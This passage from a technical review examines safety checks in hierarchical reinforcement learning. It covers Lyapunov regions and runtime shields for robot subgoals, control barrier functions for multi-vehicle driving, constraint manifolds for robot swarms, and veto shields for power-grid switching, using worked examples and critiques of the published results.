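The planner places a region of attraction around every subgoal and rejects any subgoal whose region contains an obstacle. It tests this by checking that V exceeds C at the obstacle point closest to the subgoal. This is enough for a circular region, but if the region is long and narrow, a slightly more distant obstacle point could lie inside it even when the closest one lies outside. Neighbouring regions must also overlap so that the robot can pass from one to the next.

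A shield checks the robot's position at every step. Let gₜ be the last subgoal the robot reached and gₜ₊₁ the next one.

1. If the robot is in either subgoal's region, it heads for gₜ₊₁.
2. If it was in the region of gₜ one step ago and is now in neither region, it heads back to gₜ.
3. In any other case, it heads for gₜ₊₁. This case is not supposed to occur, and the rule covers it only as a precaution against imprecision.

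The second rule interrupts one option and starts another. The fallback is the same controller with a different subgoal, so the designer doesn't need a separate safe policy.

The shield is necessary because a region's guarantee applies only while the robot heads for that region's sink. When a robot has just left gₜ for gₜ₊₁, the first region's guarantee no longer applies, and the robot may not have entered the second region yet. Until it does, only the shield keeps it near the plan.

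The rule has two weaknesses. First, it reacts only once the robot is outside both regions, where the planner has not ruled out obstacles. A robot that covers 5 cm between checks could be 5 cm outside before the rule reacts, so the planner should leave at least that much extra room. Second, the published algorithm sends the robot back for only one step. If the robot is still outside after that step, its previous position was outside too, so the third rule applies and sends it forward again. A safer version would keep it heading for gₜ until it is back inside the region.

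A margin also depends on how accurate the map is. HiSaRL includes another learned component that shifts subgoals when sensor readings contradict the map. It treats the path as an elastic band that tension pulls straight and obstacles push away. In a small maze where the map showed an obstacle larger than it was, this component made the plan less conservative, reducing the average distance between the path and the central obstacle from 51.32 to 45.27 without letting any region touch the obstacle.

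### A corridor and a tracking error

A safety margin narrows the space available for the path. In an invented example, a round robot 30 cm wide drives along a corridor 90 cm wide. At one point, a box against the wall leaves a gap of 60 cm. If the robot can stray up to e cm from its path, the planner has to keep the path at least 15 + e cm from every wall and from the box. The table shows how wide a strip remains for the path.

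| Largest tracking error | Required distance from walls and box | Strip in the open corridor | Strip beside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 35 cm | 20 cm | none |
| 10 cm | 25 cm | 40 cm | 10 cm |
| 5 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm | 20 cm |
| 0 cm | 15 cm | 60 cm | 30 cm |

If the robot can stray up to 20 cm from its path, the planner forbids every path past the box. A robot aiming for the middle of the gap would have 15 cm free on each side and would hit something only if it strayed further than that. If this happened on one trip in fifty, the planner would forbid 49 safe trips to prevent one collision. With a controller that strays at most 10 cm, the same rule allows the robot through. Better control therefore makes the option-level check less conservative, even though primitive actions are not part of the check.

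Subgoals that are farther apart require a larger margin for the same tracking error. Suppose they are 30 cm apart and have circular regions. A robot halfway between two of them and 20 cm to one side is √(15² + 20²) = 25 cm from both, so the circles need a radius of at least 25 cm to include it. With subgoals 10 cm apart, a radius of about 20.6 cm is enough. If the robot strays mainly in sharp turns, a margin set for the worst error is also larger than necessary on straight stretches.

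### A certificate with exceptions

A function such as V is often called a certificate, because anyone can check its conditions without understanding the controller. Xiong and colleagues trained five networks on different splits of the data, each with a million transitions for training and another 200,000 for testing. On average, 0.0656% of the test transitions violated the Lyapunov conditions. The best network had no violations, and the worst had a violation rate of 0.294%.

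These rates are low, but the guarantee requires V to fall at every step. If V is just below C, one exception can raise it above C, which puts the robot outside its region. Near the sink, an exception may do no harm, because V can rise a little and still be far below C. The overall percentage doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The paper describes the worst result as about 30 violations in 10,000 simulations, but the 10,000 cases were single transitions, and one drive contains many of them. If violations were independent, a 200-step drive would have a 12% chance of at least one violation at the average rate and a 45% chance at the worst rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because most violations would probably not end in a collision and real ones are likely to cluster in difficult situations.

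Even the network without violations has not been proven safe. Zero violations in 200,000 independent samples is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.0015%, and this bound applies only to states like those in the test. The recordings came from the same controller under the same conditions, so they don't cover a worn wheel or a thick carpet. If the controller keeps learning, V may no longer describe it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their function offers no verifiable guarantee, because they do not assume access to the robot's dynamics.

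In their workshop slides, Xiong and colleagues report safety violations over 1,000 simulations on each of four tasks: flights, the sweeping robot, merging into a lane and changing lanes. They compare a condition labelled "llc only", where llc stands for the low-level controller, with one labelled "with protection", and report a significant improvement over what they call the simple hierarchical structure. The unprotected system may also have followed a planner's subgoals, as that description suggests, or it may have had only the controller, as the label suggests. Either way, the comparison tests the protection as a whole and doesn't show how many violations the planner's margin prevented and how many the runtime shield prevented.

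### Moving the target at every step

The group's later paper changes both the training and the runtime rule. HiSaRL finishes training the controller before it trains the Lyapunov function, V. In the later paper, Xiong and colleagues train the two together and penalize the controller for actions that are likely to leave V high on the next step, so it learns behavior that is consistent with V.

They tested 100,000 transitions for each of four simulated robots. Training both together reduced the exceptions for every robot:

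| Robot | Numbers describing its state | Exceptions, V trained afterwards | Exceptions, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping robot | 2 | 0.58% | 0.33% |
| Point (a simple disc) | 14 | 3.23% | 1.03% |
| Car | 26 | 5.46% | 2.94% |
| Four-legged robot | 58 | 6.53% | 2.41% |

Most of these rates are far above HiSaRL's average of 0.07%, which came from its sweeping robot, the simplest of the group's examples.

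At every step, the new runtime monitor considers several possible targets on the line between two waypoints, rather than waiting for the robot to leave a region. For each target, it finds the smallest region that contains the robot's current state and draws a circle around that region. It then selects the target with the largest circle that touches no hazard, because small circles make the robot slow and cautious. The program computes the radii in advance and stores them in a table, which Xiong and colleagues can reuse on any map.

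Circles also make it simple to check for obstacles. But the program finds each radius by a numerical search from sampled starting points. This search may miss the state furthest from the target, which would make the circle too small. The paper also doesn't describe a fallback for when every available circle touches a hazard.

In the experiments, the robots crossed maps with randomly placed hazards, and a run ended as soon as the robot entered one. The researchers compared their method with two other kinds of controller, one trained with a penalty in the reward for entering hazards and the other with a limit on violations. All three followed waypoints from the same planner. The table below gives the results on the largest map, which had 128 hazards, with 100 runs per robot. Each cell shows the share of runs that entered a hazard, then the share that reached the goal.

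| Robot | Planner and reward penalty | Planner and limit in training | Planner and Lyapunov monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping robot | 83%, 15% | 84%, 14% | 3%, 97% |
| Point | 45%, 9% | 33%, 0% | 6%, 94% |
| Car | 98%, 2% | 38%, 0% | 2%, 98% |
| Four-legged robot | 44%, 10% | 59%, 0% | 8%, 92% |

Across all three map sizes, the monitored robots entered a hazard in 0 to 8% of runs, and the others in 8 to 98%. Without a monitor, following a planner could make a robot enter hazards more often. On the middle-sized map, the four-legged robot trained with a limit on violations entered a hazard in 6% of runs without the planner and in 53% with it. It didn't reach the goal in either case, but the planner's waypoints led it past more hazards.

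The experiments don't isolate the monitor's contribution, because the controllers differ as well. Isolating it would require running the new controller along the same waypoints with the monitor switched off. The exception rate was also a poor predictor of collisions, since the car had the most exceptions of the four robots but the fewest collisions.

Caution usually made the robots take longer to reach the goal. The comparison is fairest on the smallest map, where the penalty-trained robots reached the goal in most runs. Compared with them, the monitored sweeping robot needed 16% more steps, the point robot needed 27% more, and the four-legged robot needed more than twice as many, while the car needed 6% fewer.

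### Margins with stronger guarantees

If the designer knows the robot's equations of motion, a program can search for exceptions systematically instead of relying on samples. Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, do this for a planner that uses a simple model of the robot and a learned controller that follows the plan. They apply a function like V to the tracking error e itself and require

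V(e) ≥ 1 ⇒ V falls,

for every movement the planner may request and every disturbance within a stated limit. An error that starts in the set where V is at most 1 can then never leave it. The error may still vary within the set, so the robot doesn't have to settle exactly on its path, which gusts of wind would prevent anyway.

Training alternates with a solver that looks for combinations of error, planned movement and disturbance that break the conditions. Each combination it finds is added to the training data. When the solver finds no more, the conditions hold throughout the chosen search area, up to the solver's numerical precision. If the procedure reaches its maximum number of rounds first, it returns its latest result, which may still break the conditions in some cases.

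The method then encloses the possible errors in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and the planner expands every obstacle by that ellipsoid. In a simulation, a quadrotor with ten state variables flew around obstacles in winds of up to 0.1 m/s along each axis, and its errors stayed within the bounds. The bound has to hold for every movement the planner may request, so a designer could probably shrink it by limiting the planned speed, which was at most 0.5 m/s along each axis in the simulation. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

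When the robot's equations of motion are unknown, a designer can measure the margin instead. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) plan with an approximate model, run the plans on the true system, and record the largest deviation from the plan for each planning problem. With 100 problems and a target of 90%, the margin is the 91st smallest recorded deviation. The planner expands the obstacles and shrinks the goal area by this margin.

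If new problems resemble the recorded ones, the system then stays within the margin on at least 90% of them. This figure is an average over problems, so a difficult one may carry a higher risk. The recorded deviation should also cover every plan that works in the model, but the researchers tried only ten per problem, so the bound is approximate. The percentage applies to whole runs, so the risk doesn't accumulate with each step as it does with HiSaRL's rate of exceptions per transition.

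Natraj and colleagues measured the difference between a model and reality without a controller to correct the robot's course, but the same procedure could calibrate a controller's tracking error. In their simulated quadrotor tests, task completion was about 55% without a margin, about 80% with a target of 30%, and 100% with a target of 90%. These figures include only problems for which the planner found a path. It found paths for fewer problems as the margin grew, just as the box closed the corridor described above.

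A margin has to cover errors in estimated positions as well as tracking error. The safety of the planner in *SANDO* (2026) depends on a fixed buffer that must absorb both. If the robot in the corridor had a margin of 20 cm but misjudged its own position by 5 cm, its controller could stray by only 15 cm.

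## Enforcing constraints beneath learned skills in groups of robots

A margin around a planned path works as long as obstacles stay where the map shows them. When robots share a space, a clear path can become blocked within a second, and a planner that allowed for every possible movement of every neighbour would leave little room to drive. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the safety check beneath the options, called skills in the paper. A learned high-level policy picks an option for each robot with no check on that choice, and a primitive-level check constrains every control input while the option runs.

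In the driving simulations, each vehicle has five options: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane left and change lane right. "Speed up", for example, ends when the speed has risen by a set amount or a time limit runs out. When a vehicle's option ends, it chooses again while the others continue theirs. Training uses a reward for the whole group, but each vehicle chooses from its own observations, so the group needs no central controller on the road.

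### The barrier condition

A control barrier function b gives each state a number that is at least zero when the state is safe. Suppose the robot moves according to ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a, where s is its state, ṡ is the rate at which the state changes and a is the control input. The input must then satisfy

ḃ(s, a) + α(b(s)) ≥ 0,

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes under that input. The function α is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. Far from danger, α(b) is large and b may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set it is zero, so b may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves the set.

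Let b be the distance d to a wall in metres, and let α(b) = 1 × b, with a rate of 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed v, then ḃ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ d. A robot 2 metres away may approach at no more than 2 metres per second, and one half a metre away at no more than 0.5. A robot that starts 2 metres away and always drives at the limit is 0.74 metres from the wall after one second and 0.27 after two, and it never reaches the wall. A rate of 3 per second would allow 6 metres per second at 2 metres, so a higher rate makes the check less conservative but delays braking.

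Most robots control their acceleration rather than their speed, so the input does not appear in ḃ. A higher-order barrier function solves this by applying the condition twice, first to d and then to d − v. With both rates at 1 per second, the acceleration towards the wall may be at most d − 2v. A robot 3 metres away and moving at 1 m/s may still accelerate at 1 m/s², but at 2 m/s it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder.

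### Finding the nearest permitted input

A typical safety filter of this kind takes a proposed input a₀ and solves

minimise ‖a − a₀‖², subject to the barrier condition for every neighbour and obstacle,

with a restricted to what the motors can deliver. The cost is quadratic and the conditions are linear in a, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every step. Suppose the robot 2 metres from the wall wants to move towards it at 3 m/s and sideways at 1 m/s. The nearest permitted velocity is 2 m/s towards the wall and still 1 m/s sideways. (A switch in a power grid has no such slightly smaller setting, so a check there can only veto.)

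HMARL-CBF minimises a learned cost, aᵀHa + Fᵀa, under the same kind of barrier conditions, without a separate proposed input. If H is the identity matrix and F = −2a₀, this cost differs from ‖a − a₀‖² only by a constant, and the result is again the permitted input nearest to a₀. Changing H changes how the distance is weighted, for example by penalising a change in steering more than a change in acceleration.

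A second set of conditions encodes the option by requiring the vehicle to approach the option's target speed or heading at a certain rate. The optimisation may break these conditions for a penalty, but it may not break the barrier conditions. A vehicle that has chosen "speed up" behind a stationary queue therefore stays below its target speed to avoid hitting the queue.

A neural network sets H, F, the rates, and the size and shape of the safety regions around the vehicles. The guarantee covers whatever region the network sets. The published limits require only that these parameters be positive and below a maximum, which does not by itself ensure that the region is as large as the vehicle.

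### What a check at every step catches

Suppose a robot selects an option to drive forward 4 metres at 2 m/s, and another robot is standing 6 metres ahead. A check at the start approves the option because it would leave a gap of 2 metres. After one second the gap is 4 metres, and the other robot sets off towards the first at 3 m/s. If nothing interrupts the option, they collide 0.8 seconds later. The barrier condition allows the gap to shrink at no more than 4 m/s at that moment, so the first robot has to slow to 1 m/s at once. It has to stop when the gap reaches 3 metres and back away after that.

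The check also responds to disturbances, because it uses the robot's measured position. If something shoves the robot from 2 metres to 1.2 metres from the wall, its speed limit drops to 1.2 m/s at the next step. A steady push is harder to handle. If a sloping floor adds 0.3 m/s towards the wall, the model leaves the slope out, and the option always commands the highest permitted speed, the robot hits the wall after about two seconds. Lowering the limit to d − 0.3 restores the guarantee. Ahmad and colleagues mention robust barrier functions as a way to handle model errors.

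Poor execution of an option also matters less, because the barrier conditions still apply when, for example, a lane change steers badly early in training. Ahmad and colleagues report success rates of almost 100% from the beginning of training. When they replaced the options' controllers with ones that had no barrier conditions, 14% of vehicles succeeded at an intersection and none succeeded in the other four environments.

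### Traffic with up to 40 vehicles

The five environments come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Vehicles start at random points with random destinations, and the simulator adds a new vehicle whenever one arrives or crashes. Ahmad and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and ran five test episodes per seed. They tested four variants of their method, using two kinds of learning algorithm, each with and without dividing the vehicles into groups for training.

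The table gives the share of vehicles that reached their destination. The last column shows the best result among six comparison methods. For two of those methods, only the preprint by Ahmad and colleagues includes results for all five environments.

| Environment | Vehicles | HMARL-CBF, range of four variants | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 99% | 48% |
| Intersection | 30 | 93–97% | 73% |
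| Roundabout | 30 | 98–99% | 85% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 99% | 75% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 98–99% | 11% |

The comparison methods learn to avoid collisions from penalties in the reward or from limits on average violations. They trained for a million iterations, compared with 300,000 for HMARL-CBF, and according to Ahmad and colleagues they also used more than 2,000 hours of individual driving data. But HMARL-CBF started with a model of the vehicle, barrier functions and five ready-made options, so the table compares the combination of all these with methods that learn to avoid collisions. Larger penalties did not close the gap. In the bottleneck, multiplying them by ten lowered the success rate of CoPo, the best comparison method there, from 75% to 66%.

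Ahmad and colleagues also trained a policy without options, and no vehicle succeeded in any environment. That policy had penalties but no barrier conditions. They didn't test barrier conditions with a policy that chooses primitive actions directly, or a check on the choice of option, so their experiments can't show how much of the improvement comes from where the check is.

### How a guarantee fits with a 95% success rate

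Ahmad and colleagues prove that their method is safe, yet they report a "success/safety rate" of at least 95%, though one variant reached only 93% at the intersection. The rate is below 100% partly because it is the number of vehicles that reach their destination divided by the number that enter. A vehicle fails if it collides, leaves the road or runs out of time, so one that waits safely until the time limit lowers the rate without breaking any safety condition.

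When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes at the intersection from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, the success rate fell from 97% to 90%. Some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes, and others hit the road boundary. The paper does not give separate numbers for these two kinds of failure, so the collision rate is unknown.

The proof doesn't cover the collisions because it depends on assumptions that the simulator can break:

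- The model of the vehicle is correct. The barrier conditions use a simple set of equations for steering and speed, while the simulator uses a physics engine.
- The condition holds at every instant. The simulator moves in steps of 0.2 seconds. With a rate of 1 per second, the robot 2 metres from the wall travels at most 0.4 metres before the next check. With a rate of 6 per second it may approach at 12 m/s, which is 2.4 metres per step, and it hits the wall before the next check.
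- The vehicle is safe with respect to each neighbour when that neighbour first enters the calculation. In the simulator, new vehicles appear while others are driving. Vehicles that have arrived or crashed stand still for two seconds before the simulator removes them, so a vehicle close behind may suddenly face a stationary obstacle.
- Some permitted input always exists.

The rate also describes single vehicles, not groups. If 1% of vehicles failed independently of one another, a group of 40 would have a 33% chance of at least one failure. Collisions are not independent, since one crash can involve several vehicles, but a rate of 99% per vehicle still doesn't mean that 99% of groups avoid failure.

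### When no input is permitted

A robot may be unable to satisfy the barrier condition, which leaves the filter's optimisation with no solution, but this doesn't always mean that a collision is unavoidable. For example, the robot that controls its acceleration might be 2 metres from the wall, approaching at 2 m/s, and able to brake at no more than 1.5 m/s². The condition requires it to brake at 2 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution, even though the robot could stop in 1.33 metres. From 1 metre away at the same speed, the optimisation would also have no solution, and the robot would crash.

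Conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose a robot that sets its speed directly is 2 metres from a wall, and a second robot is 1 metre behind it, driving toward it at 4 m/s. The wall condition limits the first robot to 2 m/s. To keep the gap behind it from closing faster than 1 m/s, the first robot has to drive forward at 3 m/s or more. No speed meets both conditions, although the robot could meet either one alone.

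The water tank's winning region left out states like these. A barrier function excludes them only if the designer has shown that every state in its safe set has an input that satisfies all the barriers and the motor limits. Ahmad and colleagues describe no fallback for when the optimisation has no solution. Full braking would not always be safe, because in the second example the robot behind would run into the first one.

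### Poor choices and missing hazards

The barrier conditions can't make a badly chosen option useful, even when they prevent it from causing harm. When Ahmad and colleagues picked options at random but kept the barriers in place, the success rate fell from 99% to 65% in the bottleneck and to 68% at the roundabout, but only to 94% in merging traffic.

The parameters beneath the options also matter. When they were fixed at the limits of their allowed range, 52% of vehicles succeeded in the merging-traffic scenario and none succeeded in the others, even though the barrier conditions were still in place. The paper doesn't report whether the vehicles that failed crashed or stood still.

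Like the water tank's specification, the barrier conditions cover only the hazards the designer included. In MetaDrive, these are road boundaries, tollbooths and other vehicles within sensor range. Ahmad and colleagues switched off the road-boundary conditions at random, with probability one half. The success rate dropped to 55% in the bottleneck and 60% at the roundabout, even though the conditions for other vehicles remained.

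### Robots that block one another

When two robots meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, both may be commanded to drive forward. Each robot's filter permits less speed as the gap closes, until both have nearly stopped. All the barrier conditions hold, but neither robot will reach its destination. One of them would have to reverse, but a filter that selects the permitted input closest to "forward" will choose "stop" over "reverse". The policy that chooses the options therefore has to resolve the deadlock, ideally before both robots enter the corridor.

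Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, measured how often robots stay safe without reaching their goals. Their system also has two levels. A learned planner gives each robot a nearby target position, and a controller with no learned parts keeps the robot away from neighbours and obstacles on the way there. They compared the full system with two simpler versions. In the first, the robots head straight for their goals with no safety controller. The second adds the safety controller but not the learned planner.

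Each cell below gives the share of robots that stayed safe for the whole episode, then the share that also reached their goal.

| Task | Straight to the goal | With safety controller | With safety controller and learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32.2%, 32.2% | 97.6%, 49.2% | 99.8%, 87.3% |
| Reach individual goals | 62.4%, 59.9% | 98.8%, 71.0% | 99.7%, 71.9% |
| Form a line | 33.3%, 33.1% | 96.9%, 48.2% | 99.7%, 85.8% |
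| Individual goals, car-like steering | 61.0%, 59.2% | 97.2%, 54.7% | 98.6%, 64.7% |
| Drones, simple model | 74.4%, 40.0% | 99.6%, 42.9% | 99.8%, 93.7% |
| Drones, realistic model | 74.2%, 74.2% | 98.6%, 94.9% | 99.9%, 99.2% |

In the first task, nearly every robot that stayed safe without the controller also reached its goal. With the controller, 48% of the robots stayed safe but did not reach their goals. Guo and colleagues explain that robots without the planner often got stuck or took poor routes. An episode lasts only 128 steps, or 256 for drones, so some of the 48% may simply have been slow.

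The learned planner reduced that 48% to 13%. It helped much less when the robots had individual goals. In that case, about 28% were safe but had not arrived, with or without the planner. For robots with car-like steering, adding only the safety controller even reduced the number that arrived.

### Constraint manifolds

The controller of Guo and colleagues uses a formula instead of the optimisation. The planner sets a new target every eight time steps, so each target is a fixed-length option. A simple controller computes an input to move the robot towards the target, and the formula corrects this input at every step.

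For each neighbour, the constraint is h ≤ 0, with

h = (r + δ)² − distance²,

where r is the collision distance and δ is a margin that grows with the speed at which the two are approaching. The method then adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining room, and requires h + μ = 0. All the combinations of robot state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, called the constraint manifold. Every point on it is safe, because h = −μ can't be positive.

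The corrected input has three parts. The first cancels changes in h that the robot's own input does not cause, including those from its neighbours' movements. The second pulls the system back to the surface after small numerical errors. The third is the proposed input, restricted to directions along the surface.

The wall example shows how this slows a robot down. Let h = −d, so the slack μ equals the distance d. The method lets μ change at a rate of μ × u, where u is an artificial control input. (Guo and colleagues use a steeper function than μ itself, but the principle is the same.) To stay on the surface, the robot has to approach the wall as fast as the slack shrinks. If u can't go below −1 per second, the robot can approach at no more than 2 m/s from 2 metres away, which is the same limit the barrier condition gave.

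Evaluating a formula takes much less computation than solving a quadratic program. Guo and colleagues timed both on the same hardware with the same training settings. Their formula-based controller ran about 5.9 training iterations per second, while a barrier controller that solves a quadratic program ran about 0.4. They estimate that 200,000 iterations would take 9.4 hours with the formula and 136.8 hours with the quadratic program.

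They give no safety or success rates for that barrier controller, so the measured advantage is in speed. They also compared their system with DGPPO, which learns a barrier function instead of deriving one from a model. They report that their system was better on safety and success in all six tasks, but they show these results only as plots. They did not run HMARL-CBF, but they write that it performs worse than DGPPO on the same tasks, citing Ahmad and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues, however, claim high success and reward compared with a group of methods that includes DGPPO.

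Guo and colleagues prove that a whole group stays safe if every robot uses this controller and starts on its own surface. They report that fewer than 2% of robots still violated a constraint and, unlike Ahmad and colleagues, list the causes: the controller works in discrete time steps, estimates its neighbours' states from limited observations, and considers only the three nearest neighbours or obstacles. The proof also requires that each robot have no more constraints at their limit than it has control inputs, which means at most two for a robot moving in a plane. If three neighbours close in at once, the formula still returns an input, but that input is a compromise and may violate some of the constraints, whereas a quadratic program solver would at least report that it had found no solution.

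The margin δ also assumes that both robots in a pair will brake. If they are approaching each other at 2 m/s and each can brake at 1 m/s², they need 1 metre to stop. If only one brakes, it needs 2 metres. The margin is therefore too small when a person, or a robot with different software, keeps approaching.

Guo and colleagues trained the planner with three robots and three obstacles, or six obstacles for drones, and tested it with up to 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size. They report that safety stayed close to 100% while the learned methods deteriorated, and that their success rate was also the highest in most tasks. Safety could carry over because the controller has no learned parts that depend on the size of the training group. Ahmad and colleagues tested a narrower range. They trained vehicles in groups of 30 at the intersection and report success rates of 96% with 20 vehicles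 and 94% with 40.

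## Vetoing single switching actions in a power grid

A safety check on switching power lines must either accept the proposed action or substitute a different one. It cannot soften a dangerous command, as a robot's safety filter can. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) places such a check beneath a learned policy that is supposed to set longer-term goals for the grid.

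### Line loading

The experiments use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE, in which one step represents five minutes. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains its rules. Every transmission line has a thermal limit, above which it can overheat and sag towards the ground. A line's loading, ρ, is the power flowing through it divided by that limit, so a line carrying 45 megawatts (MW) with a limit of 60 MW has a loading of 0.75.

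A line that stays above 1 for too long disconnects automatically and cannot be reconnected for ten steps. Its power then flows through the remaining lines and may overload them too, so one overload can grow into a blackout. The episode ends if any generator or consumer is cut off. To prevent this, an operator can switch lines off and on or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Both cost almost nothing compared with paying power stations to change their output.

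### The veto rule

At every step, the policy proposes an action and the shield simulates its effect on the grid. The shield permits the action if

max ρ̂ ≤ ρ_max,

where ρ̂ is a line's predicted loading and the maximum runs over all lines. The main text sets ρ_max to 1.0 and the appendix to 0.98.

The paper also describes two ways to replace a blocked action. In the main text, the shield searches a small set of actions known to relieve overloads and picks the permitted one that differs from the proposed action in the fewest control changes. In the appendix, the shield does nothing for that step. The policy in the appendix can only do nothing or disconnect a single line, while the policy in the main text can reconnect lines, change generator output and rearrange substations.

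The two replacement rules usually pick the same action from the appendix's short list. If the policy proposes disconnecting line 3, doing nothing differs from that proposal by one change, while disconnecting line 5 differs by two. The search therefore selects doing nothing whenever it passes the check.

The two versions can disagree when a line is already overloaded. Suppose a storm has taken out one line and pushed the loading of another to 1.2. Doing nothing fails the check. The search might find a disconnection that reroutes the power and brings every line below 1, while under the appendix's rule the agent waits. Both versions would block an action that lowers the loading from 1.2 to 1.05, because 1.05 is still above the limit. The main text gives no rule for cases where no action passes.

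Malik mostly describes the simulation as one step long but once mentions "a short horizon" without giving its length. One step is more likely, since Malik lists one-step lookahead as a limitation and leaves longer predictions to future work. According to *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021), Grid2Op's simulation function also covers one step, and its prediction can differ from what happens next. Malik's model of the grid includes disturbances such as changing demand and sudden outages, but the veto formula leaves them out. Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant", but this holds at best for steps on which the forecast is right.

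### Does the policy choose options?

In one passage, the paper describes the high-level policy as proposing "topology goals", or desired arrangements of the grid. A goal would be an option only if it had its own internal policy and termination rule, and the paper describes neither. The high-level policy produces new probabilities for every action at every step, and the only layer below it is the shield, so it seems to choose one primitive action at a time. If so, the hierarchical system without its shield has a single layer, and the paper doesn't explain how that differs from the flat policy it is compared with.

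Other controllers for the same simulator commit to several steps. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes an earlier agent, SMAAC, whose upper level selects a goal arrangement and whose lower level carries it out through primitive actions. *HUGO* (2024) selects a target that may require changes at several substations, simulates all the changes together, and queues them if the predicted peak loading is low enough. By default, Grid2Op allows one substation change per step, so a target with three changes takes three steps. The combined simulation covers the finished arrangement but not the two intermediate ones, which corresponds to checking End but not Path in the water tank example.

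### Results on the small grid

Malik names four variants: a flat policy, the check alone, the hierarchy alone, and both together. No table for the small grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines, includes all four. Every episode on this grid stops after 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours of simulated time. The first table covers 30 episodes of normal operation.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average reward |
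|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | 1,820.4 |
| Learned policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | 2,411.7 |
| "Random Safe" | 102.1 | 0.96 | 611.2 |

The next table covers 20 episodes with a forced line outage.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
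| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Hierarchical policy with "CBF" | 200.0 | 0.83 | 0 |

The paper describes the CBF (control barrier function) filter as stricter than the shield but gives no barrier function or separate formula for it.

If the second agent in each table is the flat policy with a shield, the shield added 23 steps in normal operation and 108 after an outage. The average peak after an outage was 1.14, so the shield did not keep the lines within their limits, and a veto cannot undo an overload that the outage itself caused.

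The tables don't include an agent that never acts. Van der Sar and colleagues tested one on the same small grid without outages, in episodes of about 8,000 steps. It survived for 20.9% of an episode on average, or nearly 1,700 steps. Both learned policies may therefore have done worse in normal operation than leaving the grid alone. This is uncertain because we can't tell from the average how many episodes ended within the first 200 steps, and the two studies may have used different scenarios.

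### How permitted actions can add up to a collapse

The paper never defines "Random Safe". The closest description is of a "safety-only" variant in the appendix, which combines the shield with random action selection. If they are the same, this agent executed only actions that had passed the shield's check or replaced a blocked action. Yet it lasted 102 steps on average, compared with 188 for the learned policy with the shield. At least 15 of its 30 episodes must have ended early, because 16 full episodes would take more steps than it survived in total.

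In a hypothetical example, a city draws 100 MW through four identical lines, each with a 60 MW limit, and demand rises to 130 MW in the evening.

| Lines connected | Loading of each at 100 MW | Loading of each at 130 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.17 |

During the day, a random agent disconnects one line and then another. The shield permits both actions because the predicted loadings are 0.56 and 0.83. It would veto a third disconnection. In the evening, the two remaining lines reach a loading of 1.08. With only the appendix's actions, the agent can either do nothing, which leaves both lines overloaded, or disconnect one, which makes the overload worse. Eventually one line trips, the last one reaches 2.17 and trips too, and the city loses power. With all four lines connected, the evening loading would have been 0.54.

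Every disconnection passed the check, but each used up reserve capacity, which can't be seen from the loading at the next step. The one-step filter in the water tank failed for the same reason. If demand can reach 130 MW and the agent cannot reconnect lines, the state with two lines is outside the winning region, even while both lines have a loading of 0.83.

An agent that can reconnect lines can undo a disconnection if it acts in time. Van der Sar and colleagues chose not to test automatic disconnection without automatic reconnection because they expected permanent disconnections to be harmful.

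An agent can also fail without overloading anything. If it disconnects the only line to a village, no other line carries more power, but the episode ends because a consumer is cut off. Malik writes that the shield rejects actions that split the grid, but the veto formula tests only loading. The paper doesn't report how the "Random Safe" episodes ended, so they may have failed through overloads or through disconnections.

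Grid operators guard against lost reserves with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component fails. In the example, a check based on this rule would permit the first disconnection, because if one of the three remaining lines failed, the other two would be at 0.83. It would block the second disconnection, because only two lines would remain, and if one failed, the other would be at 1.67. The city would then enter the evening with three lines at 0.72.

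### What the number of vetoes measures

Malik counts vetoes to measure how well a policy's proposals agree with the safety limits. After an outage, the shield blocked about 15% of the non-hierarchical policy's proposals (23.6 in 158 steps), but only about one in 800 of the hierarchical policy's.

The second count also helps separate the policy's effect from the shield's. An average of 0.25 vetoes over 20 episodes means five vetoes in total, so at least 15 episodes had none. The shield changed nothing in those episodes, so the policy would have survived all 200 steps without it. The good result after outages therefore comes mostly from the policy, although the table has no row for the hierarchical policy alone.

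A low veto count doesn't prove a policy is safe. The two disconnections in the city example caused no vetoes, and a policy that always does nothing causes none while the grid is healthy. An action mask would also produce no vetoes, which may be why the CBF variant has a count of zero.

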